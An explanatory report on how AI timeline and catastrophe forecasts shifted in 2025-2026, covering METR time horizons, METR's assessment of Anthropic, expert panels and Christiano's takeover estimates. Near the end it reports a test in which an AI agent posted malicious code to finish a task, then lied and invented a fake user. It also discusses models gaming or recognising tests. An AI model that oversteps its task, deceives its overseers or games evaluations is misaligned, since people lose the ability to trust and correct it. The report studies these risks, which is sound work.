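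A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, asked 272 experts about the harm that different AI risks would do over five years. InternetUA reports that they gave a 12% chance of catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030, even with existing safeguards. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 2.5% a year, more than ten times the 0.2% from the trial's forecasters. This difference doesn't show that estimates of biological risk have risen tenfold, because the survey asked about dangerous capabilities in general. It also counted any event that killed over a million people or did more than $100 billion in economic damage, which could include a cyberattack that killed nobody.

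In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard on which several AI models forecast catastrophic risks, including biological ones, every week. The models also forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Asking the same questions every week avoids one of the problems in comparing the two human panels, but the forecasters still change because companies keep replacing the models.

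The trial's forecasters also made a conditional forecast that a future trial could test. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the 2028 risk at 0.7%, up from 0.3%. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. They thought such a result very unlikely, with a median prediction of 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The later reanalysis of the AI conversations is a reason to expect higher rates. Active Site intends to repeat the trial. If it finds the fivefold difference, forecasters who still report 0.2% will need to explain what other evidence offset that result.

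## Forecasts of advanced AI in 2025 and 2026: later, then sooner

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts of advanced AI several years later and then moved them earlier again. This small forecasting group publishes its reasons, so readers can distinguish new evidence about AI from changes to the group's calculations. Most of the shift to later dates came from changes to the calculations, while most of the reversal came from new evidence, much of which is secret.

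### Milestones and time horizons

The group's best-known forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. They forecast several milestones, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and later updates define roughly as follows:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI does the work of a leading AI company's programmers as if all were as good as the best one, 30 times as fast, and 30 times as numerous |
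| Automated coder | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work |
| Superintelligence | AI exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the typical professional, at virtually all mental work |

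Most of the group's forecasts start from METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives AI systems the same tasks and fits a curve showing how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is shorter. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the longest 50% time horizon in January 2026 at about five hours.

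To turn this into a date, a forecaster estimates how long the time horizon takes to double, guesses what time horizon a milestone requires, and counts the doublings needed to reach it.

### The summer of 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives its members' median forecasts at the time for top-expert-dominating AI, meaning the years by which they saw a 50% chance of its arrival. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

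In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was good but not a major advance. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2025) lowered the estimated chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. The estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. These changes multiply the odds by likelihood ratios of about 0.53 and 0.82.

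Greenblatt had thought AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that August, but it had not. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But automation by 2029 seemed to require AI that could reliably do month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which would take a doubling every 96 days. Greenblatt expected a doubling about every 170 days. The same data also supported automation by 2033, because progress was continuing at a good pace. The revision therefore mostly affected the early dates, which is appropriate after a modest disappointment.

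Greenblatt's August 2025 revision turned out to be in the wrong direction. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days). Greenblatt's reasoning was nonetheless sound at the time, because the fast progress of 2026 had not yet happened.

Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt and moved his forecast to the end of 2029. By November he was saying "around 2030" because, he said, events were running somewhat behind the scenario. Most of the delay in his own forecast therefore came before the group published its new model.

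### A five-year delay inside the model

The model published in December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. With typical settings, one version of the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference into approximate parts:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
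| Partly automated coding speeds up AI research less | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as staff | 1 year |
| Other settings, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years came directly from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The lower projections for computing power and staff may also reflect some new information. The rest came from revising the model. The old version assumed that doubling the research effort would always double the pace of progress, although improvements get harder to find. It also had a bug that overstated how much partly automated coding would help.

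Forecasters who find such mistakes should correct them at once. But the correction was not evidence that AI had slowed down by five years. Someone whose forecast had never depended on the old model had about 0.6 years' worth of new evidence to consider.

Kokotajlo published a list of developments that would change his timelines. He would shorten them if benchmark trends held or accelerated, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen them if revenue only doubled. He did not say by how much, but readers could check his later revisions against the list.

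He also wrote that he had private information and expected his next update to shorten his timelines. A forecast should already include any change its author expects, so his published forecast was probably a little later than what he believed.

### The most likely year and the median

In January 2026, newspapers reported the new model as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied that several articles had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one.

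The most likely year and the median year can be far apart in a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% each in 2029 and 2030, 8% in 2031, and smaller chances in each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance of arrival doesn't pass 50% until 2031. A journalist who quotes 2027 one year and 2031 the next will report a four-year delay even though the forecast has not changed.

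Some articles also credited Kokotajlo with the default forecast on the group's website, which used Lifland's settings. In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Both medians had moved much further before. Kokotajlo's moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020, and Lifland's from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 in January 2024.

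### Faster progress and a lower bar

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave four main reasons. METR had a new version of its task set. New models had done well on it. Both forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling faster, every 4 months for Kokotajlo and every 4.5 for Lifland, instead of every 5.5. And Kokotajlo now thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

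A simple extrapolation shows how much the last two reasons matter. The longest 80% time horizon that April was about 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours:

| Time horizon needed | Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12 | 5.5 | 66 months |
| 3 years | 12 | 4 | 48 months |
| 1 year | 10.4 | 4 | 42 months |

The faster pace shortens the forecast by 18 months and the lower bar shortens it by six. The group's model includes other effects and gives earlier dates, but the lower bar clearly contributed. Lowering it was a judgement about what a benchmark means rather than a measurement. Lifland's forecast moved about as far without a lower bar.

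Part of the faster pace measured in 2026 came from METR's switch to a new version of its task set. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so the switch alone would turn a doubling time of 5.5 months into about 4.6 months. With only seven systems, the true figure could be anywhere from 4.0 to 5.4 months, so the switch might explain nearly all of the faster pace or hardly any of it. If the new tasks are the better measure, the forecasters were right to revise, but partly because earlier progress had been faster than they thought.

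The new models were new evidence, and Kokotajlo had said in December that this kind of result would shorten his timelines. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would probably fall back in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly expand reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Kokotajlo had also thought a slowdown more likely than not within a year or two, but METR's November figures show no sign of one.

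### Three methods in August

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described the August change as slight. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was now November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. The main change was to the method, which now included forecasts based on AI revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The group added these because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs.

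The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed from AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20:

doublings needed = log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 4.2

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

The forecast's weak point is its starting figure for uplift. A METR experiment had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave a figure of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, while starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. Such surveys need caution, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier one at Anthropic for its sample size and framing, among other problems.

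All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the settings for all three.

The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. The overall probability that a milestone arrives by some date must also account for a possible deliberate slowdown. For example, suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by that date at full speed and a 10% chance after a slowdown. If a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening, the overall probability is 80% × 60% + 20% × 10% = 50%.

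### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

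METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

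Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of it.

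Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. One way to get this figure is to credit AI with 80% of a doubling, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. Replacing the doubling with the lower estimate of 1.4 gives only 1.4^0.8 ≈ 1.3. All the update's forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The update's forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

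| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 | |
| January 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower events and a changed model |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New models, new task set, lower bar |
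| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and data |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | METR's report |

### What outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on the removed evidence.

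METR's conclusions are therefore a better guide than the published evidence, since Anthropic chose which evidence to remove but not what METR concluded. An outsider must still trust METR's judgement on a hard question, because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR has little financial reason to favour Anthropic. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

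An earlier statement by Anthropic shows why outside access helps. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. A confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. From that version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a reader would hardly have guessed it. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

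### A surprise the model gave under 4%

Less than three months before METR's report, Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. A result this unlikely should make people trust the model less. How much less depends on how well the alternatives predicted the result and how reliable the report is.

Suppose an outsider in October thought there was a 70% chance that the model was broadly right. If it was wrong, the outsider would have given such a speed-up a 25% chance. On learning for certain that the speed-up was real, the outsider should lower the 70% to 27%:

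(70% × 4%) ÷ (70% × 4% + 30% × 25%) ≈ 27%

But the outsider has only METR's report. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting something like this if the speed-up was real, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. Trust in the model then falls only to 55%, because the report might be mistaken, and the probability that the speed-up is real rises from 10% to 41%. If Anthropic published the hidden evidence, and outside checks supported METR and cut the chance of a false alarm from 10% to 2%, that probability would be 78%. With these invented figures, the redactions leave outsiders about half as confident as they could be.

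One response from Lifland and colleagues was to keep the existing model and use only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. This is the right calculation if the model is sound and events happened to follow one of its less likely paths. If the model is wrong, the few matching simulations may fit the present for the wrong reasons, and their predictions for next year are of little value.

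The other response was to try simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The latest date came from extending the trend in people's own reports of how much AI helps them, a method that doesn't use METR's estimate. The spread of well over a year between methods represents the uncertainty better than any one median. The group looked for the reason its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

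The largest part of the December 2025 delay came from a lower estimate of how much partly automated coding would speed up research. But METR's report suggests that AI was already speeding up research a great deal, and the group estimated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the original scenario. It was right to fix the old model's errors, but on this point they may have made its forecast more accurate.

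### Matched answers from a larger panel

The AI Futures Project has only a handful of forecasters, who mostly share a view of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a broader panel, surveyed from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost.

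The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Because the 2050 date is conditional, someone who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 and even odds by around 2057. Lifland's median for a roughly comparable milestone that spring was around 2033.

The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Eighteen days after the survey opened, while it was still running, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

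The experts' longer forecast looks worse. They gave even odds that the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Their two median answers imply that it would more than double in about eight months, then take at least three years to grow by slightly more than that again. The medians may come from different people, but no trend in the data suggested such a sudden slowdown.

Unlike the two biosecurity panels, this panel had one question on which researchers could compare the same people's answers over time. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point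 and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The averages rose because people changed their minds, though not by much. The question was about impact, so the answers don't show whether the panel had changed its dates for AGI.

### How recent forecasts scored

Epoch AI, a research group, examined forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task within a decade or so. Some of the median forecasts were remarkably close:

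| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted real-world effects less accurately than they predicted most benchmark results. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. A year of benchmark results can't easily settle that disagreement, because some people with long timelines also expect high scores but doubt that the scores mean much.

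The errors in 2026 were more one-sided, with most forecasts too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and only the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on the hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of these problems.

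Some of these forecasts were scored before their deadlines, which overstates how often forecasts were too slow. If AI has already passed the level forecast for December 2026, that forecast counts as too slow in October, but one that is too fast can't fail until the end of the year. The same kind of selection once made the predictions in lists of failed AI predictions look too optimistic. Early scoring doesn't explain the largest misses, since AI beat some forecasts by years.

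Cotra's experience shows the risk of correcting too far. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March the forecast looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In November, public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the January forecast no longer looks bad.

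### From benchmarks to real work

Sceptics argue that these trends measure the kind of work at which AI is improving fastest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work, because the chart covers software tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures around 2024, but warned that it might not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, where companies can train AI by automatically checking its answers.

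In its November update, METR tested this objection with tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is good evidence that the public models of late 2026 were not superhuman AI researchers, because such researchers would need excellent judgement about which experiments to run. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

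The public evidence is also limited. In Costa's audit, 73% of the quantitative results came from a single METR programme. Only seven of 62 AI systems had both a published time horizon and an estimate of training compute, so nobody can say with much confidence how one depends on the other. Any mistake in METR's figures carries over to the dozens of forecasts that use them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that many people shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic, and their new timelines would share any mistake in it.

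METR's trend has held up well to one check. In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed it in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3. If time horizons double every four months, an error that large would move a forecast date by only about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the longer tasks, which might distort the doubling time.

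Far more depends on what time horizon AI needs before it can replace programmers. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he did not know whether the required 80% time horizon was one month or a hundred years. Those are about ten doublings apart, so even if everyone agreed on METR's measurements and the trend continued perfectly, the date would remain uncertain by almost three and a half years.

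## What faster or slower AI progress does to estimates of catastrophe

Forecasters who expect advanced AI sooner usually put the risk of an AI catastrophe higher, but how much higher depends on how dangerous they think the AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast AI timelines in spring 2026 and catastrophes a few weeks later. It gave separate catastrophe figures for slow and rapid progress, so readers can calculate how much a change in expected speed should change the risk estimate.

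### The panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the world's people die within five years, with AI as the direct cause. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these risks:

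| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for laws and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one that large could happen.

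These figures imply that slow progress would reduce the danger as well as delay it. If it only delayed the danger by twenty years, the slow scenario's risk by 2050 would equal the rapid scenario's risk by 2030, and both are indeed 1%. But the slow scenario's risk by 2100 would also equal the rapid scenario's risk by 2080, which is about 8% on a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2100. The median expert put the slow scenario's risk by 2100 at 2%. Someone who held all the median views would therefore have to think that AI is much less dangerous if it arrives slowly, or that it may never become powerful enough to do such harm.

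### What the forecasters had to imagine

The panel had used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios since 2025. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots make coffee and load dishwashers. No scenario described AI stagnating, so the choices may have pushed people towards expecting more progress.

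Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel's report, replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality *best*, so anyone who expected stagnation could choose the slow one. Murphy added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Events have since supported their view, at least for mental work. In that scenario, AI rarely produces new solutions to difficult problems, but in September 2026 AI agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The 2% risk by 2100 therefore applies to a future that already looks unlikely.

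Bouchard also objected to how the panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, described the scenario probabilities. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the experts had actually estimated what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of them will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025, after Bouchard and titotal had pressed the point. The 23% can still serve as a rough starting figure, because an expected vote share is also the chance that a panellist picked at random will choose that scenario.

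The wording of a question can matter far more than this when probabilities are small. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples of rare events to guide them. The panel's 0.08% could therefore easily be off by a large factor. The fivefold gap between the scenarios is probably more reliable, since the same people answered both questions in the same form. However, people who see a slow and a rapid scenario side by side may feel they ought to give different answers.

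### The sum with two scenarios

If progress must be either slow or rapid, the overall risk is the average of the two figures for 2100, weighted by the probability of each scenario:

risk by 2100 = 10% × P(rapid) + 2% × (1 − P(rapid)) = 2% + 8% × P(rapid)

A forecaster might put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If she gives rapid progress a 25% chance, her overall estimate should be 4%. If news from the AI companies raises that chance to 50%, her estimate should rise to 6%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress raises her estimate by only half, because she sees a 2% risk even if progress is slow. News about speed alone can't raise her estimate above 10%, since that is the risk she assigns when rapid progress is certain.

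The sum's biggest omission is the moderate scenario, which panellists in 2025 expected to get about half the votes. It also leaves out the possibility that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and then speeds up, except to the extent that the experts allowed for this in their 2%. It combines medians that may come from different people. And it counts only disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, so it excludes a future in which AI takes control and most people survive.

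It also holds the 2% and the 10% fixed, although whatever changes a forecaster's view of the speed of progress may also change their view of the danger.

### How the danger could change

Some arguments imply that faster AI progress is more dangerous, and others imply that it is less dangerous. The table shows how each would change the sum, using invented effect sizes.

| What the forecaster comes to believe | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall, 25% chance of rapid | Overall, 50% chance of rapid |
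|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's figures are right | 2% | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| Safety work and law will fall further behind | 2% | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| Delay stores up computing power | 5% | 10% | 6.25% | 7.5% |
| Visible progress provokes precautions | 2% | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Models behave worse than expected | 4% | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Models behave better than expected | 1% | 5% | 2% | 3% |

The panellists feared fast progress mainly because it would leave too little time for safety work and lawmaking. Their 10% estimate presumably already accounts for that shortage, so a forecaster who starts from 10% and adds more for lost time counts that shortage twice. Raising the estimate to 14% makes sense only if the forecaster thinks the panel underestimated the problem.

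One reason to fear delay is that unused computing power can build up. If a law or an agreement stops companies from training larger models while factories keep making chips, the first company to resume can use all the new chips at once. If computing power doubles every year, a three-year pause would allow an eightfold jump. Something similar happened by accident in the 1990s, when AI programs began to catch up with thirty years of improvement in ordinary computers. But computing power builds up during a pause only if people keep buying chips they can't fully use, so it wouldn't build up during a slowdown caused by a chip shortage.

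Fast progress can also make governments act. On 12 June 2026, two days after the panel's survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's newest models. The median expert gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2030. Disasters might also serve as warnings. Experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, with even odds that it would come by 2035 if it came at all. In the table, the forecaster's probability of rapid progress rises from 25% to 50%, but precautions cancel the whole effect and the risk stays at 4%.

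This argument is weakest when progress is fastest, because governments need time to act on a warning before a catastrophe. If AI goes from alarming to uncontrollable within a few months, they may not have finished drafting the rules by then.

Evidence about how models behave can change the sum more than any of these, because it bears on the danger however fast AI arrives. For example, *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, posted malicious code to a public software site to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied and invented another user to back up the lie.

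Good behaviour by a model should also change the estimate, but probably by less than bad behaviour does. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended. Suppose a trustworthy model behaves well in 95% of tests, and a model that has learned to game its tests behaves well in 80%. One bad result then multiplies the odds that the model is gaming its tests by 20 ÷ 5 = 4, while one good result multiplies them by 80 ÷ 95, or about 0.84. It would therefore take about eight good results to cancel one bad one. This assumes the results are independent, but a model that can recognise a test may pass all eight because it recognises them.

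Good results from today's models may also be weak evidence about much more capable ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thinks that the leading companies' plans for controlling such models could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

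### When rising worry makes sense

A useful check on changes in estimates like these is Carlsmith's rule that nobody should be more than 50% confident that their own probability will later double. If someone puts the risk at 4% but is 60% sure they will later put it at 8%, their expected future estimate is at least 60% × 8% = 4.8%, so 4% is too low.

In the two-scenario sum, a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 25% chance starts with an estimate of 4%, which has a 75% chance of falling to 2% and a 25% chance of rising to 10%. A forecaster who gives rapid progress an 80% chance starts at 8.4% and will probably become more worried, but only slightly, because the estimate can rise only to 10%. If either forecaster learns that progress is rapid and jumps to 30%, they must also have learned something else about the danger, or their earlier figures were wrong.

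Carlsmith also applies the rule to sceptics who are waiting for a respectable signal. A sceptic might put the risk at 0.1% but be willing to move to 1% if a leading scientific journal published the argument for it. If there is a 10% chance of such a paper, that possibility alone contributes 10% × 1% = 0.1%, which is the whole estimate and leaves no risk in the futures without a paper. The rule also applies to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster should see less than a 1% chance of ever becoming only 99% sure.

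The forum post *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* explains why it can be a mistake to take the rule further, as some people advise, and move an estimate that has risen year after year straight to the end of its trend. Suppose that either AI will cause a catastrophe or somebody will find a way to make it safe, at a moment nobody can predict. Each year without a solution makes the catastrophe slightly more likely, but a solution would bring the estimate down to almost nothing.

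Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in ten years and a 90% chance that somebody finds a solution first, spread evenly over the next nine years. After five years without a solution, the risk has risen to 10 ÷ 50 = 20%. In the sixth year, there is a one-in-five chance that a solution appears and the risk drops to zero, and a four-in-five chance that none does and the risk rises to 25%, so the expected risk is still 20%. Someone who raised their estimate to the trend's endpoint after five years would be ignoring the 80% chance that a solution is still to come.

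A sudden jump in an estimate is right when the belief rested on one specific obstacle that is now gone. But a steady rise can mean that someone has been counting the same evidence repeatedly. A commenter on the post gives the example of hearing several people announce a new belief, one after another, when they all have the same undisclosed evidence. In that case, the right correction is to lower the estimate instead of following the trend.

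Both mistakes were possible in November 2026, after METR's report on the speed-up at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought many of the people who then shortened their timelines should have done so earlier, and asked what they had expected METR to find. He also worried that some had overreacted and now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### Christiano's warning

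Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. When he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI in September 2026, he warned of a meaningful risk that people would permanently lose control of AI in the very near term. He put figures on that risk in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) and gave new ones in November, speaking as a private citizen.

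| Date | Period | Assumption about development | Risk of losing control to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| September | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November | One year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow it | Significantly more than 10% |
| November | Three years | As fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |

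The coin flip comes from a lecture in Toronto that Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. Christiano used "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals make the important decisions and nobody can stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require any deaths. His figures therefore cover more kinds of disaster than the panel's. They also cover a much shorter period.

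The coin flip assumes that nobody slows down, and the 15% doesn't, so the difference between them doesn't show that Christiano's three-year estimate more than tripled in two months. Someone who held both views at once would need to give full-speed development at most a 30% chance, because 30% × 50% = 15%. At exactly 30%, there would be no risk left if development slowed, but Christiano said the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. His overall estimate has therefore almost certainly risen, though it is unclear by how much.

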